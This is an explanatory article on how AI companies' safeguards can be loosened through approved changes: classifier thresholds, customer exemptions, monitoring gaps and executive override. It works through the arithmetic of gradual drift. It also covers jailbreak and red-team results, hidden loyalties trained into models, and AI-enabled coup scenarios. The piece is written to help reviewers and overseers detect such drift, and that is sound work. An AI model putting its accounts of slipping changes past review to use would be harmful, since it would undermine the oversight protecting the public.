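# Weakening AI safeguards through authorized policy and configuration changes

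## What does it mean to weaken an AI safeguard by an authorized change?

An authorized weakening is a change that reduces what an AI safeguard stops, made through the company's normal process by someone entitled to make it. Safeguards are the rules, training methods, filters and monitoring that companies use to try to keep the large language models they offer to the public from helping with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. They can fail because an outsider tricks the model or steals it, or because an insider changes them. An insider is anyone with legitimate access or authority in the company, from an engineer to the chief executive.

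Suppose a manager at an AI company runs a classifier, a separate model that scores each request for signs of weapons work and blocks any request that scores above a threshold of 0.5. Researchers at several pharmaceutical customers complain that the classifier keeps blocking ordinary questions about vaccines. The manager proposes raising the threshold to 0.7, attaches the complaints and a test on harmless requests, and sends the proposal to change review, where staff examine, test and approve changes before they take effect. A colleague finds the proposal reasonable and approves it. The company's published rules stay the same, but the classifier no longer blocks requests that score between 0.5 and 0.7, including any dangerous ones.

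Nobody in this story has broken a rule, and the manager may well be right. But the complaints are evidence only of the classifier's false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it blocks. People whose harmful requests succeed do not write in about it, so the complaints can't be used to estimate the miss rate, the share of harmful requests that the classifier lets through. The company therefore receives pressure to loosen the classifier without seeking it, but has to collect the evidence against loosening. Such pressure is ordinary in business. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed a data retention policy after business customers raised concerns about how it would store and review their information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

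### The layers and who can change them

A classifier is one of several layers of safeguards. The top layer is the usage policy, a company's published rules on what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's Safeguards team writes its policy (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). The text of a policy blocks nothing by itself, but the other layers are based on it. Anthropic tests new models for adherence to the usage policy before release, so if someone deletes a prohibition, a model that would have failed the test can pass it.

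The layer below the policy is the model's training. Safeguards staff and the teams that fine-tune the model discuss which behaviours to build in, and they can alter the reward models that score its answers during training. This layer is slow to change because a new behaviour requires new training. A company can much more quickly edit the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a model before the user's messages. Anthropic lists adjusting the system prompt as one remedy when its staff find harmful outputs in a model already in use.

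Anthropic runs several classifiers at once during a conversation, each designed to detect a particular harm. When a classifier detects one, Anthropic can add steering instructions to the system prompt or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the response. Its enforcement team audits the classifiers, and the company continually refines the rules and thresholds that trigger action against accounts, according to an older Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*.

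An account's customer class can determine which of these layers apply to it. A company may also grant an exemption, which lets a named customer or use skip a safeguard that applies to others. Exemptions are part of the design. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes access controls for trusted users, with exemptions from classifiers, among its protections against biological and chemical weapons. Whoever maintains the list of trusted accounts therefore has a good deal of power over which accounts the classifiers cover.

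The last safeguard is monitoring. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for misuse that is visible only across many of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists similar tools for use after launch: classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's defences more broadly as model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring.

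The two companies' governance documents are safety frameworks, which are published accounts of how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Both companies have a formal process for changing them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. At OpenAI, a range of senior officers may propose an update, the legal function oversees the process, and material updates go to a board committee "for oversight", a weaker term than approval. Both companies keep a changelog that lists what they changed between versions.

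The formal process for revising the framework applies to its text. Staff can change a threshold or a list of exempt accounts without reopening the framework, because these belong to the live configuration (the settings, prompts and lists that the running system uses). Anthropic has committed to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as an earlier generation, but somebody still has to judge whether each edit respects that commitment. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes regular updates to both the company's usage policy and its classifiers, so a harmful change would arrive among many ordinary ones.

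### Five kinds of change

The changes that can weaken these layers fall into a few types, which differ mainly in where they leave a trace.

- Editing a rule. Someone narrows a prohibition, adds an exception or replaces a flat ban with a condition. If the rule is public, outsiders can compare the old and new wording.
- Reclassifying a customer. The rules and the classifiers stay as they were, and one account moves to a class where fewer of them apply.
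- Retuning a threshold. The classifier goes on running and blocking, only less often. How much protection goes with it depends on how harmful and harmless requests spread across the scores.
- Granting an exemption. This resembles reclassification but concerns a single named customer or use, and without an end date it can outlast the reason for it.
- Narrowing what the company monitors. Staff stop reviewing one product, keep records for a shorter time or sample fewer conversations. No new request gets an answer, but the company loses the evidence it would need to judge the effect of its other changes.

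### Bypass, error and justified loosening

Weakening a safeguard by an authorized change leaves behind a proposal and an approval. This differs from bypassing the safeguard, as a user does by wording a request to fool the classifier, or an engineer does by switching it off without permission. Both kinds of bypass break a rule, which security staff can look for. The nearest established concept to an authorized weakening is insider risk. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) follows a 2009 White House definition in tying insider risk to the misuse of authorized access, and extends the concept to AI models that hold such access themselves. The difficult word in that definition is "misuse", because it depends on what the access was for.

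Suppose a test finds that almost no harmful requests score between 0.5 and 0.7. If that is right, the manager's edit is a justified loosening, because the vaccine researchers get their answers and little protection is lost. If the manager trusted the test but its data was two years old, and newer kinds of harmful request cluster at 0.6, the edit is an honest error. In a third case, the manager picked 0.7 because they knew that an associate's requests score about 0.6. The number, the complaints and the approval are the same in all three cases, and each fits the definition of an authorized weakening. The cases differ only in purpose and effect.

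The effect of a change is easier to establish than the intent behind it. A reviewer can run the classifier on known harmful requests at both thresholds and count the misses without judging the manager's character. The count would reveal a weakened safeguard whether the change was a mistake or deliberate. It would not be enough to show that the change was wrong, since a company may reasonably accept a few more misses if the classifier obstructs much less medical research. Some gaps also don't begin with an edit that someone could review. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, a gap covering about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

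### Executives and removable rules

An authorized change is more dangerous when the person making it runs the company and wants the model's help personally. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this possibility in a study of how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. Its scenarios assume systems well beyond today's, better than the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Safeguards that make such a system refuse to assist a coup would hinder anyone plotting one. They argue that the most significant threat to these safeguards comes from insiders, especially senior executives, who may have or demand permissions that let them use a model without guardrails or train a hidden loyalty into it.

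One scenario describes what amounts to an authorized weakening, though it does not use the term. An AI company is building a system to replace its senior engineers. Some staff want the system to follow ethical constraints beyond the law, but management argues that this would hurt productivity and gets its way. The finished system will follow unethical but legal instructions, including some that could later help a coup. Nobody in the scenario needs to have been thinking of a coup when the company made the decision.

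Executives' first place on the list is open to dispute. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of backdoors and secret loyalties in AI models, ranks nation-states as the likeliest attackers and insiders as moderately likely. But it agrees that executives face weaker constraints than other insiders, because they often have authority to override security controls. Davidson similarly said in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that few checks on the chief executives of AI companies work in practice. As a sign of where this leads, Davidson cited Elon Musk, who Davidson said was altering the chatbot Grok's prompts to promote political views Musk likes. Davidson also put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10 percent, but called the number "very made up".

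Forethought observes that laws are hard to establish and hard to remove, while internal company policies are easier to establish and also easier to remove. Thresholds, exemptions and system prompts are among the rules that are easier to remove, so an executive who wanted to remove them would often not need unauthorized access.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a power-seeking leader could remove many of the protections they propose. They reply that removal is harder when a safeguard is well established, when people understand the reasons for it and when it does little to reduce productivity. The invented case illustrates this on a small scale, because the manager's whole argument rested on complaints, and a classifier that seldom interfered with vaccine researchers' work would have caused none. A low false positive rate therefore helps protect a safeguard from the company's own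 staff. The three add that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance, so even a removable safeguard may prevent most attempts.

Both points have limits. A weak justification is a problem only for someone who has to justify the change, and an executive with override authority may not have to. Opportunism can also increase the risk, since a series of loosenings for commercial reasons can create an easy opportunity that nobody planned. The stronger protections on their list involve other parties. A government cannot unilaterally rewrite the terms of service for the AI it buys, and powerful people who would lose information if a company dropped its transparency measures have a reason to resist.

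Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate much of AI research, developers restrict the ability of staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to circumvent an internal usage policy. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it alone. Controls on circumvention also do not determine who may amend the policy.

*Autocratic Legalism* (2018), by the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, describes a close parallel in constitutional politics, where elected leaders use their mandates and lawful reforms to dismantle the limits on their own power. When Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary added judges to the Constitutional Court, it also gave the court a large number of individual complaints to hear, so critics could not tell whether Orbán was packing the court or giving it the staff it needed. Scheppele advises looking beyond the single reform for a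 sustained attack on the institutions that check the leader, and a board could judge a series of safeguard changes in the same way.

### What "detectable" means

Calling a change detectable leaves out most of what matters: who could notice it, how soon, and whether that person could do anything about it. The answers vary greatly between observers.

The reviewer in the invented case is best placed to stop the change, because they see the edit before it takes effect and can refuse it. But the manager chooses what to attach for the reviewer, and may also be the reviewer's boss. A colleague who reads the live configuration might notice the new threshold a week later and could report it. Anthropic has a process for anonymously reporting noncompliance with its framework, with a choice of recipients and quarterly updates to the board. But an approved change may not look like noncompliance to anyone.

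Board members are told of changes to the framework as part of the procedure, but they would hear of a change to a threshold only if someone thought it worth raising. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and has committed to discussing noteworthy changes to its protections there, so the board and the public might learn of the threshold change within six months if the company judged it noteworthy.

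Some outsiders may also know more than others about a safeguard's weaknesses. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that evidence about defences against insiders go mainly to regulators in confidence, since a malicious insider could exploit the details. It also notes that leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against the most sophisticated insiders. A regulator might then know of a weakness and have legal power to act on it, while the public sees only a summary. Forethought would share the information more widely, with a significant number of employees, officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies, and give auditors enough access to check its accuracy.

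How soon a change must be reported depends on the harm it could cause. If a company loosens its safeguards a little every month, a report after six months still leaves time to reverse the drift. But if a manager raises a threshold so that one associate can get one answer, only the person reviewing the change could have prevented the harm.

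## How much protection can small setting changes remove?

If a company loosens a classifier a little at a time, the protection it loses depends on how far apart harmless and harmful requests score. In a simple model, harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 4, and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. These scores are in standard deviations, unlike the manager's classifier's scores, which ran from 0 to 1. The distance between the two averages, d = 4, measures how well the classifier separates the groups.

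Let Φ(x) be the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below x. Half of the distribution lies below its mean, so Φ(0) = 0.5, and Φ(2.33) is about 0.99. With a threshold of t, the two error rates are:

- false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)
- miss rate = Φ(t − d)

At t = 2.33, the classifier blocks 1% of harmless requests and misses 4.7% of harmful ones. With a higher t, it blocks fewer harmless requests but misses more harmful ones.

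### Four small steps

Suppose the company responds to complaints by halving the false positive rate four times, purely by raising t.

| False positive rate | Threshold t | Miss rate | Misses compared with the last version | Misses compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.7% | – | – |
| 0.5% | 2.58 | 7.7% | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.25% | 2.81 | 11.6% | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
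| 0.125% | 3.02 | 16.4% | 1.4 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.0625% | 3.23 | 22.0% | 1.3 times | 4.7 times |

With each change, the company can truthfully tell customers that it has halved the number of wrongly blocked requests, and the threshold never moves by more than 0.25. But the share of harmful requests that get through rises nearly fivefold, from 47 per 1,000 at the start to 220 per 1,000 at the end.

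Reviewers who compare each version only with the last one will have trouble seeing this, because every approved loosening becomes the standard for judging the next. A rule that no change may raise misses by more than two thirds would let all four steps pass. Judged this way, the steps even seem to get milder, although the number of additional harmful requests missed per step grows from 30 to 55 in a thousand. If reviewers instead compared every version with a fixed early baseline and allowed at most twice its miss rate, they would approve the first halving and refuse the second.

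Each halving also benefits customers less than the one before. Out of a million harmless requests, the first halving unblocks 5,000 and the last unblocks 625. For each harmless request unblocked, the last halving adds about fifteen times as many missed harmful requests as the first, because the harmless requests that a high threshold still blocks are the ones that look most like harmful requests. A score of 2.33 is about 4 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, and a score of 3.23 is about 135 times as common.

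People who want a dangerous answer can also retry. If each attempt succeeded independently, someone who tried ten wordings would get at least one past the original classifier 38% of the time, and past the final one 92% of the time.

These exact figures don't carry over to a real product, because real scores don't follow a neat normal distribution and attackers change their wording in response to the classifier. But the trade-off runs in the same direction for any classifier whose scores for the two groups overlap.

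### Better detection or a moved threshold?

A company can also cut false positives by building a classifier that separates the groups better, which means a larger d. To reach 0.0625% while still missing only 4.7% of harmful requests, it would need a d of about 4.9. A reviewer can find out which of these happened by working out d from both error rates:

d = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(miss rate)

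Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The formula gives 2.33 + 1.67 = 4.0 for the original classifier and 3.23 + 0.77 = 4.0 after the four halvings, so detection hasn't improved. If the miss rate had stayed the same, the result would have been 3.23 + 1.67 = 4.9. The false positive rate is 0.0625% in both cases, so a reviewer who sees only that rate can't tell them apart.

A single update can improve the classifier and loosen its threshold. Suppose better training raises d to 4.4 and the company still sets the threshold for 0.0625% false positives. The classifier then misses 12% of harmful requests, so more than twice as many get through as before, even though the company could correctly announce a better classifier and fewer blocked customers.

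The formula assumes normally distributed scores, but reviewers can compare classifiers without it. They can set the new classifier's threshold so that it blocks the same share of a set of harmless requests as the old one, then count how many of the same harmful requests each one misses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did something close to this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Before comparing two systems' resistance to attack, they set both to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%, so a false positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing what traffic it was measured on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on misuse detectors for Google's models, sets separate targets for false positives and misses. One of its false positive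 targets covers only "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Published results for Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic introduced its current approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its researchers write a "constitution" of rules about allowed and forbidden content, generate synthetic examples from it and train classifiers on them. The first generation of classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these classifiers also cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompting techniques that get around safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, so they missed about 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Putting the 0.38-point increase and the 5% miss rate into the formula gives a d of about 4.3.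 The model's d of 4 is therefore plausible, although the attacks were test cases and not real traffic.

In a month-long trial on live traffic, the successor flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic presents as an 87% drop. Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the previous generation, which refused 0.073%, the drop is about a third.

Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tested four systems by trying to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

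| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk attacks found | Attacks per thousand attempts | Refusals on Anthropic's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads each answer together with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system, with a cheap classifier screening for a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
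| Final system, with a probe of the model's internal activations as first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Both refusals and successful attacks fell from the previous generation to the final system, which is a sign of better detection. The evidence on attacks is thin, though, because the last row is based on a single successful attack. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. A separate test on about 7,000 stored attack exchanges also favoured the final design, because combining the probe with a small classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

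The attack rate measures how hard it is to find a working method, so it is also different from a miss rate. Someone who has found a method can reuse it. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, against the two-stage system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Retuning Claude Fable

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow Anthropic to offer Claude Fable to all users. The company has retuned these safeguards several times since it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and said it was working to reduce false positives. When a classifier triggers, an older and less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.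 Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It describes this "safety margin" as adjustable. A wider margin blocks more harmless requests but gives more confidence of catching harmful ones. In the model's terms, widening the margin means lowering t.

The first retuning made the classifiers stricter, after Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often, by an amount Anthropic didn't specify.

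Complaints created pressure to loosen the safeguards. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was working to reduce false positives "as fast as possible". Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the blocking of harmless biology questions had become a running joke. In August Anthropic announced that it had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says staff rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. It says they then verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use biology (work that can serve good or bad ends).

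Anthropic gave no miss rate from before or after the August change. Both announcements included a number for the type of error that had fallen, but none for the type that had risen or might have risen.

The protection lost when false positives are cut by 85% depends on the starting rate. In the model, moving the threshold to cut false positives from 1% to 0.15% raises misses from 4.7% to 15%. But Fable 5's classifier blocked almost all biology queries at launch, and a cut from 90% to 13.5% would leave the model's miss rate below 0.2%. The high starting rate and the retraining both make a large loss of protection less likely, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether one occurred without the classifier's miss rates.

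Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 measures both sides of the trade-off in cybersecurity by comparing models on recall (the share of harmful examples that the classifiers flag, or 100% minus the miss rate) and on how often they block defensive work. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, and its classifiers "fully saturate" the recall test. A saturated test is a poor baseline because a classifier can get worse at catching harder requests without its score dropping.

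Anthropic also ran a more demanding test, in which an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model and can rewind and try again after being blocked. The company had changed the tasks since its earlier reports, so it reran older models on the new version to keep the results comparable. It found that Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

Fable 5.1 also has a looser rule than Fable 5 on source code, and will help any user look for vulnerabilities in it. When a rule is loosened, letting through some requests that used to count as misses now counts as correct, so the measured miss rate can fall even as more requests get through. A fixed baseline therefore has to keep both the old requests and the old labels for whether each should be blocked.

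The number of safeguard breaks a test finds can depend heavily on how the policy labels requests, as outside testing of Fable 5.1 shows. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking the model's safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic concluded that all 11 involved only requests that its policy allows, in most cases because the testers had split a task into parts that were each defensive or educational. The testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

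### Several layers at once

A classifier's misses do less damage if another safeguard catches them. Suppose a harmful request has to get past three layers that each miss 5% of such requests, independently of one another. Then 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%, of harmful requests get through. If each layer's miss rate drifts to 20%, 0.8% get through, 64 times as many. Three teams might each defend a fourfold increase in their own layer's miss rate, and none of them would see the combined increase unless someone tested the layers together. Exempting an account from just one of the original layers would let through 20 times as many of its harmful requests.

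Real layers aren't independent, because a request disguised well enough to get past one classifier is more likely to get past another, especially if both were trained on similar examples. If three layers missed exactly the same requests, they would protect no better than one, letting through 5% at first and 20% after the drift. That is only a fourfold increase, but the starting rate is 400 times higher than the one calculated by multiplying the layers' miss rates.

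Cunningham and colleagues found that how much safeguard layers depend on one another varies with their design. On attempted jailbreaks, the scores of two separate classifiers agreed more closely than those of a classifier and a probe, even though the training data came from the same distribution. If several layers are trained on the same rules, a single edit that narrows those rules also weakens every layer the company then retrains on them.

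In some layered safeguards, a harmful request gets through if any one layer misses it. In Anthropic's final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the stronger classifier, which doesn't check the rest. If each stage independently misses 5% of harmful requests, the system lets through 9.75% of them, and if the miss rate is 20% at each stage, it lets through 36%.

Raising the first stage's threshold therefore removes protection, even though that stage forwards requests and doesn't refuse any. Staff could propose raising it just to save money on computing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade with two thresholds, in which the share of requests that fall between them determines the extra computing cost. Reviewers who treat the threshold as a budget setting may not ask for a miss rate.

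Monitoring after the fact is a further layer, and Anthropic has published both error rates for it. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assessed the safety of each conversation after responding. At a false positive rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, for miss rates of 22% and 6%. An average miss rate could hide a change that affected only the most serious cases.

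Both figures depend on the assumption that the stronger classifier's verdicts are correct, so harm it overlooks doesn't count as a miss. Such blind spots occur in practice. Since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, and a miss rate based on what those methods flagged could not have included it.

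## How do customer classes and exemptions remove safeguards?

A company that doesn't want to loosen a classifier for everyone can switch it off for the customers who complain. The manager in the invented case could have left the threshold alone and exempted the pharmaceutical companies, and the classifier would have kept screening every other account. This is often the better choice, and leading AI companies now do it routinely. But safety then depends on whom the company exempts and how closely it monitors them afterwards.

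### Why companies exempt some customers

A classifier has little information about the person asking a question. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that safety systems without this context sometimes arbitrarily refuse legitimate requests and answer harmful ones. Wybitul would give dual-use answers only to verified users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the same reason for a programme aimed at security researchers. Its example is a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which a developer might make to fix them and an attacker to exploit them.

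Biologists have a similar problem. Even after Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026, an older model still answered questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design instead of Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and promised those users trusted access. They can now apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI built a separate model for biologists, which has been available to eligible organizations worldwide since September, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

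Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also argues that letting customers with a legitimate need apply for an exception helps security, because fewer people then have a reason to look for jailbreaks.

### How an account becomes exempt

Anthropic's early exemptions went to organizations it already had a relationship with. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company checked that an organization was legitimate, had basic security measures and had complied with the usage policy. It then turned off certain classifier actions for that customer and kept the right to turn them back on if it found misuse.

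The cybersecurity programmes of late 2026 are more elaborate. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two.

| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations, with no default limit on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations, up to 75 users |
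| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users, after a review involving the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Individuals and organizations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Approved organizations, with a few individuals as exceptions |

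The evidence Anthropic wants depends on the applicant. A penetration testing firm applying for Red Team Access can cite a recognized accreditation or recent credit for a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without either must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. An outside firm called Persona verifies businesses before OpenAI makes its own checks, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. A purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval.

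These requirements test the applicant but constrain the employee who decides much less. In its 2025 report, Anthropic judges it unlikely that someone seeking a weapon would exploit an exemption, either by winning approval or by stealing an approved customer's API key (a credential that lets software use the model under that customer's account). Both routes start with an outsider, whereas when safeguards are weakened through authorized changes, a reviewer or the reviewer's boss may want a particular account to pass. The evidence requirements help in that case only if a second person can see the evidence the reviewer relied on.

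Approval also gives some power to insiders at the customer. For most business users, neither company's programme takes effect until one of the customer's administrators turns it on and chooses who gets access. Anthropic enforces its user limits automatically in its developer console. If an organization exceeds the cap for Red Team or Specialized Access, all its workspaces lose that access until it is back within the limit.

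### What an exemption switches off

An exemption can remove a classifier, but it can also give the customer a model with different training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures these effects separately by testing how often the company's models fulfil advanced requests, such as those to bypass authentication or chain several exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
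|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the system-level guardrails that screen cybersecurity requests. This made almost no difference here because GPT-5.6 Sol still refused. Red gives the customer a model that OpenAI trained to refuse less, and without that second layer of protection nearly every request succeeded. Blue's effect was small partly because the test contains only the kind of request that Blue isn't meant for. The guardrails may have blocked far more on ordinary defensive work.

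A tier's effect also depends on the model. OpenAI publishes a grid showing whether each tier gets standard safeguards, reduced refusals or no access on each model. Blue customers get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval on top of Red, and it went at first to a small number of customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). OpenAI is working on reduced refusals for Blue customers on Astra. When it introduces them, safeguards will weaken for every Blue customer who uses that model. No account will have changed class and nobody will have granted a new exemption, so a reviewer who watches only for new names on the list would miss the change.

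Some blocks remain even for exempt customers. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* allows more detailed answers on dual-use biology but still blocks answers associated with weaponization.

### What replaces the blocks

When Anthropic introduced its exemptions, its safety framework required it to show that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". The framework's examples were vetting, secure access, monitoring, logging and incident response. Anthropic also paid outside firms to watch black markets for stolen API keys, particularly those of exempt organizations. If Anthropic learned of a change that could materially weaken its case for the safeguards, its Responsible Scaling Officer had to investigate and act within 30 days.

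Several newer controls target theft. In the lowest tier, Anthropic limits API keys to seven days and will stop allowing them on December 15, 2026. OpenAI requires individual members to use a physical security key. By default, its API accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses. The company also trained that model to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

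Replacing a block with monitoring weakens protection, because monitoring usually catches misuse after the customer has the answer. Cutting off an account on the second day of a long hacking campaign may prevent most of the damage, but it would do little to stop someone who needed a single answer. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards were based on the assumption that a would-be weapon maker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, and the company acknowledged that its protection is lower if a small amount of help is enough.

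Customers can also be exempt from the monitoring. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. But an organization that already has a data retention exemption for the Claude Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally with zero data retention, which means Anthropic doesn't store its conversations. Each exemption may be reasonable on its own, since a bank might need one for its security testers and the other for its clients' privacy. Together, they remove the block and much of the evidence meant to compensate for its removal.

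An earlier October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* shows how two exemptions can interact. The programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Amazon's Bedrock cloud service didn't yet support such review, so Anthropic admitted Bedrock customers only if they had a data retention exemption. As a result, every Bedrock account with access to the less restricted models was also exempt from the usual monitoring. Anthropic's later rules for Bedrock require customers to store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, using a system that Anthropic hasn't yet made generally available.

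Daybreak approval doesn't cover zero data retention, which customers must request separately from OpenAI. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI generally requires projects with zero retention to use an additional arrangement called Private Safety Processing. This is the better rule in principle, because customers exempted from one control have to accept another.

### Why the overall miss rate hides an exemption

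Let m be the classifier's miss rate on ordinary accounts, and let e be the share of all harmful requests that come from exempt accounts. The classifier misses everything from the exempt accounts, so:

total miss rate = (1 − e)m + e

If the earlier model's m is 4.7% and exempt accounts send 0.1% of all harmful requests (e), the overall miss rate is 4.8%. The exemption raises the customer's own miss rate from 4.7% to 100%, but it raises the company's overall rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Even if staff knew the old rate exactly, they would need about 200,000 harmful requests to detect the increase with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors). Exempt accounts would have to send about 3% of all harmful requests for the overall rate to reach 7.7%, as it did when the company first halved its false positive rate.

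The same arithmetic is the best argument for exemptions. That first halving let through another 30 of every 1,000 harmful requests. If the customers who complained send only one of every 1,000 harmful requests, exempting them lets through at most one more per 1,000 and solves their problem completely.

But e doesn't stay fixed. People with harmful aims will try to get into the exempt group, because an exempt account is worth more to a thief or an impostor than an ordinary one. And e doesn't matter to an insider who wants to help one associate, because the associate needs only one account without a block.

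In practice the overall figure may not rise even by a tenth of a point. Staff who send test attacks from an ordinary account measure m, which no exemption affects. If they use live traffic, they may label an exempt customer's requests as permitted and so not count the answers as misses. A company can avoid both problems by keeping a test account in every customer class, sending the same harmful requests from each, and reporting the results separately. It would then see 4.7% for one class and 100% for another. If an exemption leaves some safeguards running, the test would also show whether they still work.

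### Facebook's cross-check lists

The best-documented exemption list is Facebook's cross-check, or XCheck, which the company created as quality control for enforcement against prominent accounts. Wrongly deleting a newspaper's or a celebrity's post caused bad publicity, so Facebook gave such posts an extra review before acting. In *Facebook Says Its Rules Apply to All* (2021), Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal used internal documents to show that the programme covered at least 5.8 million accounts by 2020. Facebook shielded some of them from enforcement altogether. For others, it left rule-breaking posts up pending a review that in many cases never happened.

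These exemptions could cause serious harm. In 2019 a famous footballer posted nude photographs of a woman who had accused him of rape. The post stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views. According to an estimate in one internal summary, rule-breaking posts under cross-check received at least 16.4 billion views before Facebook removed them.

The list grew because many teams could add to it and few people had reason to remove anyone. An internal document that Horwitz quoted described lists scattered around the company with no clear owner, which protected some persistent rule-breakers and left out people who needed protection. Each addition may have been defensible, since Facebook's mistakes did cause trouble.

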